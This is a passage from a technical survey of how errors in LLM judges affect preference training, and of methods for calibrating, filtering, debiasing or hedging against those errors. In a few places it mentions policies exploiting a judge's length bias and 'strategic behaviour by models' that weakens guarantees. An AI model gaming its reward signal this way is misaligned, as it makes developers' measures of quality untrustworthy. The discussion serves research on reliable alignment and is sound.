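GPT-4o judged these to be large improvements, and the trained eight-billion-parameter Llama scored higher than the untrained 70-billion-parameter version. But Mistral's responses became more than five times as long, and GPT-4o's ratings did nothing to discourage length. The correction for length provides only limited reassurance, because nobody has validated it for responses of 7,500 characters or for GPT-4o as the judge. The longer responses may contain more useful information, but a policy exploiting a verbosity bias would also write longer responses, and the trivia experiments showed that the effect of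 rewarding length spreads readily to new questions.

GPT-4o rated the training responses, supplied the example responses, served as the opponent and judged the result. Tsai and colleagues tried to reduce this overlap by having Llama 3.1 70B rate the training responses instead. The length-controlled win rate rose by 8.4 points with Llama's ratings, compared with 13.6 with GPT-4o's. The difference of about five points could mean that GPT-4o gives better ratings, or that it scores policies higher when they were trained on its own ratings. The experiment can't separate these explanations because GPT-4o still judged the result.

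No people judged the responses. Under the uniform error bound, each of Llama's two win rates could be off by as much as ε, in opposite directions, so the true improvement is at least 12.8 points minus 2ε. It is certain to be positive only if ε is below 6.4 percentage points, and GPT-4o's root-mean-square error on standard test sets was several times that. People may well prefer the trained model, but these results don't establish that they do.

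A small blinded comparison in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) suggests that such gains can be real. By majority vote, four LLM judges preferred the trained policy in 63.3% of cases and its starting model in 13.3%. Human annotators, also by majority vote, preferred the trained policy in 50.7% and the starting model in 8.7%, with many more ties. If a tie counts as half a win, the trained policy scored 75% with the LLMs and 71% with people. The annotators were not experts, and a policy trained with a different reward could easily show a wider gap between LLM and human scores.

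The DNO experiments also provide little evidence about the Nash guarantees, whichever judge one trusts. In theory, DNO rewards a response with its win rate against the current policy. Win rates differ by at most 1, so the training target for any pair is at most σ(1) ≈ 0.73, but the practical version treats the higher-rated response as a certain winner. Its ratings are single scores, so they can't represent the preference cycles that Nash methods are meant to handle. GPT-4o's own response always came last in the list, so any position bias would affect it every time. The results in the table come from the last policy, while DNO's convergence guarantee covers only the average policy.

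## Methods for correcting judge error or training despite it

Developers who can't replace a judge can read its win probabilities more carefully, discard its least certain verdicts, or use a small number of human labels to cancel its average bias. They can also train a policy that loses little when the judge is wrong. Some of these methods reduce the average error and the others reduce the harm that errors do, but none puts an upper limit on the uniform error ε.

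### Better probabilities from the same judge

A judge that grades responses from 1 to 9 assigns a probability to every grade, but developers often keep only the most likely one. Suppose the judge gives response A a 7 with probability 0.6 and an 8 with probability 0.4, and gives response B a 7 with probability 0.6 and a 6 with probability 0.4. Both responses have a most likely grade of 7, but the average grades, 7.4 for A and 6.6 for B, show that the judge prefers A.

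*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* compared using a judge's most likely grade with using the average over its grade distribution. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 combinations of judge, prompt and test set. Much of the gain came from breaking ties. When GPT-4o graded responses one at a time without written reasoning, its most likely grades tied on 17% of pairs from the test set RewardBench, and the average grades picked the better response in 72% of those ties. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 35% and 69%. On MT-Bench, averaging lowered Llama's root-mean-square error from 0.38 to 0.32.

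Written reasoning can reduce this benefit, because the judge commits to one line of argument before it grades. Reasoning cut the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's grades from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama's average grades ranked 79.3% of RewardBench pairs correctly without reasoning and 72.7% with it. But small models that had to pick a winner instead of grading often needed the reasoning. Without it, Prometheus-2-7B's accuracy on MT-Bench fell from 75.4% to 33.4%.

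Averaging the judge's possible grades, weighted by their token probabilities, requires access to those probabilities but no human labels or extra queries. It lowers the average error by removing rounding error. But a systematic bias, such as a preference for long answers, shifts the whole distribution of grades and therefore the average, so the uniform error may not change.

Human labels can remove some of that bias. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) introduces CaLLM, which corrects a judge's probabilities after the judge produces them. Its goal is multicalibration, which means calibration within each of many groups of pairs and at each level of confidence. The earlier judge was calibrated overall but overrated long responses and underrated short ones. Calibrating the two kinds separately would remove that error.

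CaLLM combines the judge's stated confidence with a numerical summary of how the two responses differ. An algorithm called MCGrad uses human-labeled pairs to search for groups in which the judge is overconfident or underconfident, and corrects the judge's confidence in those groups. Developers don't have to name the groups. Some bias can remain in a group if the summary misses a part of the judge's error that is related to group membership.

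Supplying the group's label directly removes this problem. The remaining bias of group g among pairs in confidence band I is then at most

α τ_g / P(g, I),

where α is the tolerance of the calibration, P(g, I) is the share of all pairs that belong to both the group and the band, and τ_g is at most half the square root of the group's share. Suppose α is 0.01 and the whole group falls in one band. A group that makes up a tenth of all pairs can keep a bias of at most 0.016, but for a group that makes up one pair in 10,000 the limit is 0.5. The uniform error depends on the single worst pair, which is rarer still. CaLLM can therefore lower the average error substantially without limiting the uniform error.

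In tests on five datasets with the open model Muse-Glimmer-30B as the judge, CaLLM reduced calibration error by a median of 64% for groups based on position, 60% for length and 46% for whether the judge and writer came from the same model family. Supplying the groups explicitly cut the length error by a further 32% on average. Accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, and log-loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, fell by 24%.

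Accuracy rises only if more reversals correct an error than introduce one. If CaLLM reverses 10% of verdicts and the new verdicts have an average estimated probability of 0.6 of being correct, accuracy should rise by 0.1 × (0.6 − 0.4), or two percentage points, minus an allowance for imperfect calibration.

These corrections used human labels for four fifths of each dataset, from about 570 pairs to about 59,000, and helped most on the large datasets. CaLLM needs only one judge query per pair. The study tested the judge's verdicts but did not train a policy on them. In training, a correction for long responses should still work if the policy writes more of them, as long as they resemble those in the calibration data. It may not work if the policy finds a new kind of long response that the judge overrates.

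### Discarding doubtful verdicts

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, keep only the verdicts whose uncertainty is below a threshold. The judge compares each pair in both orders, and SCOPE measures uncertainty by the entropy of the averaged probability p̄,

−p̄ log p̄ − (1 − p̄) log(1 − p̄),

which is highest at p̄ = ½. Suppose the judge gives response A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.2 when it comes second. The average is 0.55, so SCOPE treats the pair as very uncertain although the judge was confident both times.

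To set the threshold, developers need pairs with human labels and a target error rate α. They choose the highest threshold for which

(wrong verdicts accepted) − α · (all verdicts accepted) ≤ −1.

With α = 0.1, this allows at most 9 mistakes among 100 accepted verdicts, or 49 among 500. The −1 accounts for the possibility that the next verdict is wrong.

According to the theorem, the average error rate among accepted verdicts on new pairs is then at most α, provided that the new and labelled pairs are exchangeable. This holds if both are random draws from the same source. Even then, the claim is slightly too strong. Suppose a judge is wrong on 20% of pairs and its uncertainty is unrelated to whether it is wrong. Any verdict that SCOPE accepts has a 20% chance of being wrong, so SCOPE can meet a 10% limit only by accepting none. But in 11% of samples, the ten least uncertain labelled verdicts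 are all right, and SCOPE then accepts some new verdicts.

The judges that Badshah and colleagues tested had more informative uncertainty. With 1,000 labelled pairs for calibration and a target error rate of 10%, the average error rate was between 9.7% and 9.9% for all four judges on all three main datasets. On MT-Bench, SCOPE accepted 25% of verdicts from Qwen2.5-7B and 54% from Llama-3.1-70B. Lowering the target to 5% reduced these shares to 2% and 7%.

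Many of the discarded pairs are probably close calls. Even a perfect judge often fails to match a single person's label on these, so SCOPE has to discard most of them to reach a low error rate. This only leaves DPO with less training data, but it is a bigger problem for methods that estimate a response's win rate against the current policy, because the win rate should include close calls.

SCOPE lowers the average error rate of the verdicts it keeps, but it requires two queries per pair and a set of human labels. It doesn't limit the error on any particular pair or category. With a 10% limit on average error, every verdict in a category that makes up 5% of those accepted could be wrong, and the trivia experiments showed that policies readily learn errors that follow a category. A judge that favours long answers in both orders can also be wrong with high confidence, and SCOPE would accept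 those verdicts.

The guarantee can fail once the policy changes, because its new responses are no longer exchangeable with the calibration data. Suppose the judge's accepted verdicts are wrong 5% of the time on ordinary pairs and 60% of the time on pairs containing a certain kind of authoritative filler. If such pairs make up 2% of the accepted verdicts during calibration, the overall error rate is 6.1%. If training raises their share to 30%, the error rate rises to 21.5% at the same threshold. Badshah and colleagues warn that distribution shifts and strategic behaviour by models can weaken the guarantee. Developers can recalibrate on the current policy's responses, but each recalibration needs new human labels.

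### Using a few human labels to correct many judge labels

Human labels can correct the training loss directly, without changing the judge's verdicts. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, do this in a method called debiased DPO, or DB-DPO. Let h be the lead in reward that the policy gives response y over y', and let a label be 1 if y wins and 0 if y' wins. The DPO loss for a label z is then

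log(1 + e^h) − zh.

Write Z for a person's label and Ẑ for the judge's. Developers want the average loss with Z but mostly have Ẑ, so they use the identity

E[loss with Z] = E[loss with Ẑ] − E[loss with Ẑ − loss with Z].

They estimate the first term on the right from N pairs that only the judge has labelled, and the second from n pairs that both a person and the judge have labelled. In the second term log(1 + e^h) cancels, which leaves the training loss

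(1/N) Σ [log(1 + e^h) − Ẑh] + (1/n) Σ w(Ẑ − Z)h.

If the judge prefers y and the person prefers y', the last sum pushes h down. On average, this correction exactly cancels the judge's bias, however large. The weight w corrects for differences between the models that generated the two sets of responses. It is the pair's probability under the model that generated the judge-labelled responses, divided by its probability under the model that generated the human-labelled ones.

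Xia and colleagues assume that people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. They prove that the difference in average true reward between the DB-DPO policy and the best policy for the human DPO loss is at most of order

(1/(βc)) [(v/N)^¼ + (vν/n)^¼ + √ν · (error in w)].

Here v measures the complexity of the class of policies, ν is the rate at which the judge's labels differ from people's, and c is the lowest probability that the reference policy gives any response. If the weights are known, the bound goes to zero as the number of each kind of label grows, even if the judge stays biased. The examples that reach the 2ε bound show that training on the judge alone can't achieve this.

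The second term approaches zero slowly, since halving it takes 16 times as many human labels, or four times as many under stronger assumptions. The bound is also numerically useless for long responses, because c is then extremely small.

A poor judge can make the corrected estimate noisier than one based on human labels alone. Suppose developers want to estimate how often people prefer the first response in a pair, and the true rate is one half. With n human labels alone, the variance of the estimate is 0.25/n. If developers add unlimited judge labels and apply the correction, the variance is ν/n, where ν is the fraction of pairs on which the judge disagrees with people. This assumes that the judge's mistakes favour the first and second responses equally often. In this example, the judge helps only if it disagrees with people on fewer than 25% of pairs.

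A flexible policy can also overfit the correction. On a human-labelled pair that the judge got wrong, the last sum pushes h in one direction with constant strength. If the policy memorises such pairs, h can grow without limit. The theorem rules this out by assuming bounded rewards.

Xia and colleagues built three biased judges. One favoured the first response when the choice was close, one favoured longer summaries, and one favoured text to which it assigned high probability. The judges agreed with the target labels on 63% to 67% of pairs. A fifth of the training labels were clean, meaning they came from the target source instead of the biased judge. The table shows each policy's win rate against the starting model's continuations for film reviews, and against responses from the dataset for the other tasks.

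| Task and grader | DPO, mixed labels | DB-DPO, mixed labels | DPO, all labels clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, sentiment model | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Summaries, GPT-6-luna | 71.9% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
| Dialogue, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |
| Dialogue, GPT-6-luna | 53.8% | 55.4% | 58.9% |

DB-DPO recovered between 28% and 55% of the performance lost to the biased labels. The dialogue gains are small relative to their 1.9-percentage-point margins of error, and each figure comes from a single trained policy. When only 5% of the summary labels (about 740 pairs) were clean, DB-DPO still raised the win rate, as judged by Claude Haiku, from 67.1% to 69.5%.

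In these experiments, a sentiment model supplied the clean labels for the film reviews and Claude Haiku supplied the rest, so none came from people. The main comparisons also leave out a policy trained only on the fifth of the pairs with clean labels. Since these judges disagreed with the target labels on at least a third of pairs, that policy might have done as well as DB-DPO.

A related method, DIPO, applies the same correction to the judge's estimate of a win rate, so it doesn't need the Bradley-Terry assumption. Its weights depend on how often the current policy produces each human-labelled response, and they can become very large as the policy moves away from those responses. The same coverage problem weakens average-error bounds. In the experiments, Xia and colleagues kept the weights between 0.8 and 1.25, which reduces noise but also limits how much the correction can adjust as the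 policy changes. DIPO raised the summary win rate from 65.6% to 69.8% under Claude Haiku, but under GPT-6-luna the win rate fell slightly, from 67.7% to 67.0%.

In *DIAL*, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) calculate when using judges improves on human comparisons alone. They rank N models with Bradley-Terry scores, using many judge comparisons and n human ones. With human comparisons alone, the expected excess loss in predicting people's choices is about (N − 1)/(2n), because there are N − 1 free scores to estimate. If the judges' verdicts leave only d numbers to estimate from human comparisons, the loss is about d/(2n) + Δ, where Δ is the loss from any mismatch between judges and people, which more human comparisons don't reduce.

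With 20 models and d = 1, relying on the judges is better as long as the number of human comparisons, n, is below 9/Δ, which is 900 when Δ = 0.01. DIAL can choose how much to rely on the judges by estimating how well each weighting would predict a human label left out of the fit. Its experiments rank models but don't train any.

### Choosing which pairs to label

Developers can get more from a limited budget by labelling the most informative pairs, but this choice can also increase the effect of a judge's bias. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, describe each pair by X, the difference between the two responses' features, and assume a Bradley-Terry reward that is a weighted sum of the features. Let δ = P̂ − P* be the judge's error on a pair, and ξ the distribution of the pairs that developers choose. The key quantity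 is

b_ξ = E_ξ[δX].

The term b_ξ is the average push that the judge's errors give to the feature weights when those weights match people's true preferences. If b_ξ is zero, the errors cancel, and with enough labels the fit recovers the true reward.

Suppose the first response in every pair is one unit more accurate than the second, and people prefer the first 60% of the time. The judge prefers it 70% of the time on coding questions and 50% of the time on poetry questions. If the two kinds of question are equally common, b_ξ is zero and the judge's labels give accuracy the right weight, 0.41. If a rule for selecting informative pairs instead picks nine coding questions for every poetry question, b_ξ is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.08. The judge then prefers the more accurate response 68% of the time, and the weight rises to 0.75, although neither the judge nor people's preferences have changed.

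Nuisance-Adjusted Optimal Design (NAOD), the method that Du and colleagues propose, models the bias explicitly. People's log-odds are θ·X, and the judge's are θ·X + a·W, where W describes features that may bias the judge, such as a difference in length. A fit to human and judge labels together estimates both θ and a. The information that the labels provide about θ is then

A − C D⁻¹ Cᵀ,

where A is the information about θ if the bias were known, D is the information about the bias, and C measures how much the two overlap.

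Suppose a judge labels 100 almost evenly matched pairs, and each label provides 0.25 units of information. If the better response is always the longer one, X and W are both 1 on every pair, so A, C and D are all 25. The information about quality is 25 − 25²/25 = 0, because these labels can't separate quality from length. If the better response is longer in half the pairs and shorter in the rest, C is zero and all 25 units remain. NAOD searches for pairs of this second kind and prioritizes features whose weights most affect the policy.

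Du and colleagues tested NAOD on human comparisons from Chatbot Arena with 17 judges, 15 random splits of the data, and 15 budgets, which ranged from 32 to 512 new human labels and from 256 to 1,024 judge labels. They calculated the regret of the policy that each fitted reward would produce. Regret is the policy's KL divergence from the policy of a reference reward, multiplied by the penalty weight. NAOD reduced average regret by 29.1% compared with the same selection rule without the adjustment for bias, and by 18.9% compared with D-optimal design, a standard selection method.

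This regret is a proxy, because the reference reward is itself fit to human labels and Du and colleagues did not train a language model. Accuracy in predicting people's choices rose only from 58.21% to 58.27%. NAOD also requires knowing which features bias the judge. Du and colleagues learned these from 8,575 earlier pairs with both human and judge labels, which don't count towards the budgets.

In a simulation with 960 new human labels and 960 judge labels, NAOD did worse than the simpler rule when there were few earlier pairs, about as well with 960, and better with 1,920. Like DB-DPO, NAOD reduces the effect of the judge's uniform and average errors on the reward but leaves the errors themselves unchanged.

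### Training for the worst plausible preferences

Ahmed and colleagues treat the judge's win probabilities as the centre of a set of plausible preference functions. Their method, Robust Nash Alignment, allows every function p with

Σ KL(p(y ≻ y') ‖ P̂(y ≻ y')) ≤ ρ,

where the sum runs over all pairs of responses to a prompt and each term compares two probabilities as if they belonged to biased coins. The number ρ is the radius of the set. Training looks for the policy with the highest payoff against the worst opponent under the worst function in the set. If people's true preferences belong to the set, this worst case is a guarantee about people.

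Suppose there are two responses and no KL penalty between policies, and the judge prefers a to b with probability 0.51. A radius of 0.005 allows this probability to be wrong by about 0.05 in either direction. The judge's Nash policy always answers a, so in the worst case it wins 46% of the time. A policy that answers a with probability 0.6 and b with probability 0.4 wins at least 47.6% of the time, and at least 49.6% if the judge is right. When the judge prefers a with probability 0.9, the same allowance for error doesn't change the policy, which always answers a.

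This hedging reduces the damage from the judge's errors but does not reduce the errors themselves. If the judge rates many responses as equal, the earlier lower bound still applies, and no policy can guarantee a win rate much above ½ − ε.

Finding the robust policy is difficult because the worst opponent depends on the worst preference function and vice versa. Ahmed and colleagues replace the problem with a game between four players. One chooses the policy, one the opponent and one the preference function, while the fourth sets a price γ for exceeding the radius. All four update at once, using an optimistic method that extrapolates from their last two gradients, and the algorithm returns the average policy. After T rounds, its worst-case payoff is within

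O(1/√T) + ργ_min

of the best possible, where γ_min is the lowest price allowed.

The second term doesn't shrink with more training. The proof requires γ_min to be at least 1/(4τ), where τ is the weight of the KL penalty, so the term is at least ρ/(4τ). At τ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.2, values from one of the experiments, this lower bound is 1, as large as the full range of a win rate. A further assumption removes the term, but Ahmed and colleagues state that none of their experiments verifies the guarantees.

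Choosing the radius ρ is also hard. Developers can set it from the number of labels if the only error is sampling noise, but repeated queries don't reveal a judge's systematic bias. The radius limits the total error over all pairs, so it has to grow with the number of responses. To allow an error of 0.05 on every pair when the judge's probabilities are all near one half, ρ has to be 0.015 for three responses, 0.14 for eight and about 10 for 64. But a radius of 10 also allows 14 of those pairs to change from an even split to a unanimous preference, which makes the policy hedge against very unlikely populations.

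The first experiment used 60 prompts, each with three responses whose preferences formed a cycle with one very narrow majority. When the training and test radius were the same, the robust policy had a higher worst-case payoff than NashMD, the non-robust baseline, on every prompt. The average gains were 0.016, 0.031 and 0.049 for radii of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. But the policy trained with a radius of 0.4 did worse than the baseline on average when the test radius was 0.05 or 0.1.

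In the second experiment, three simulated groups of annotators ranked eight continuations of each film review, and the groups' shares varied across the preference functions. The robust policy matched or beat NashMD under at least 77% of these functions at every combination of radii. This measure counts ties as wins and ignores the size of the margin. Larger training radii, which make the policy more cautious, gave lower scores.

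For the third experiment, Ahmed and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to summarise Reddit posts, using a small pairwise judge called PairRM. This version needs no new human labels, but it requires training a second policy as the opponent and a model of the preference function. Three other LLMs compared the policy's summaries with those of the NashMD policy on 1,000 prompts. With a training radius of 0.01, the robust policy won 71%, 58% and 49% of comparisons under the three LLMs. With a radius of 0.05, it won 63%, 62% and 73%, so the best radius depended on which LLM judged the summaries.
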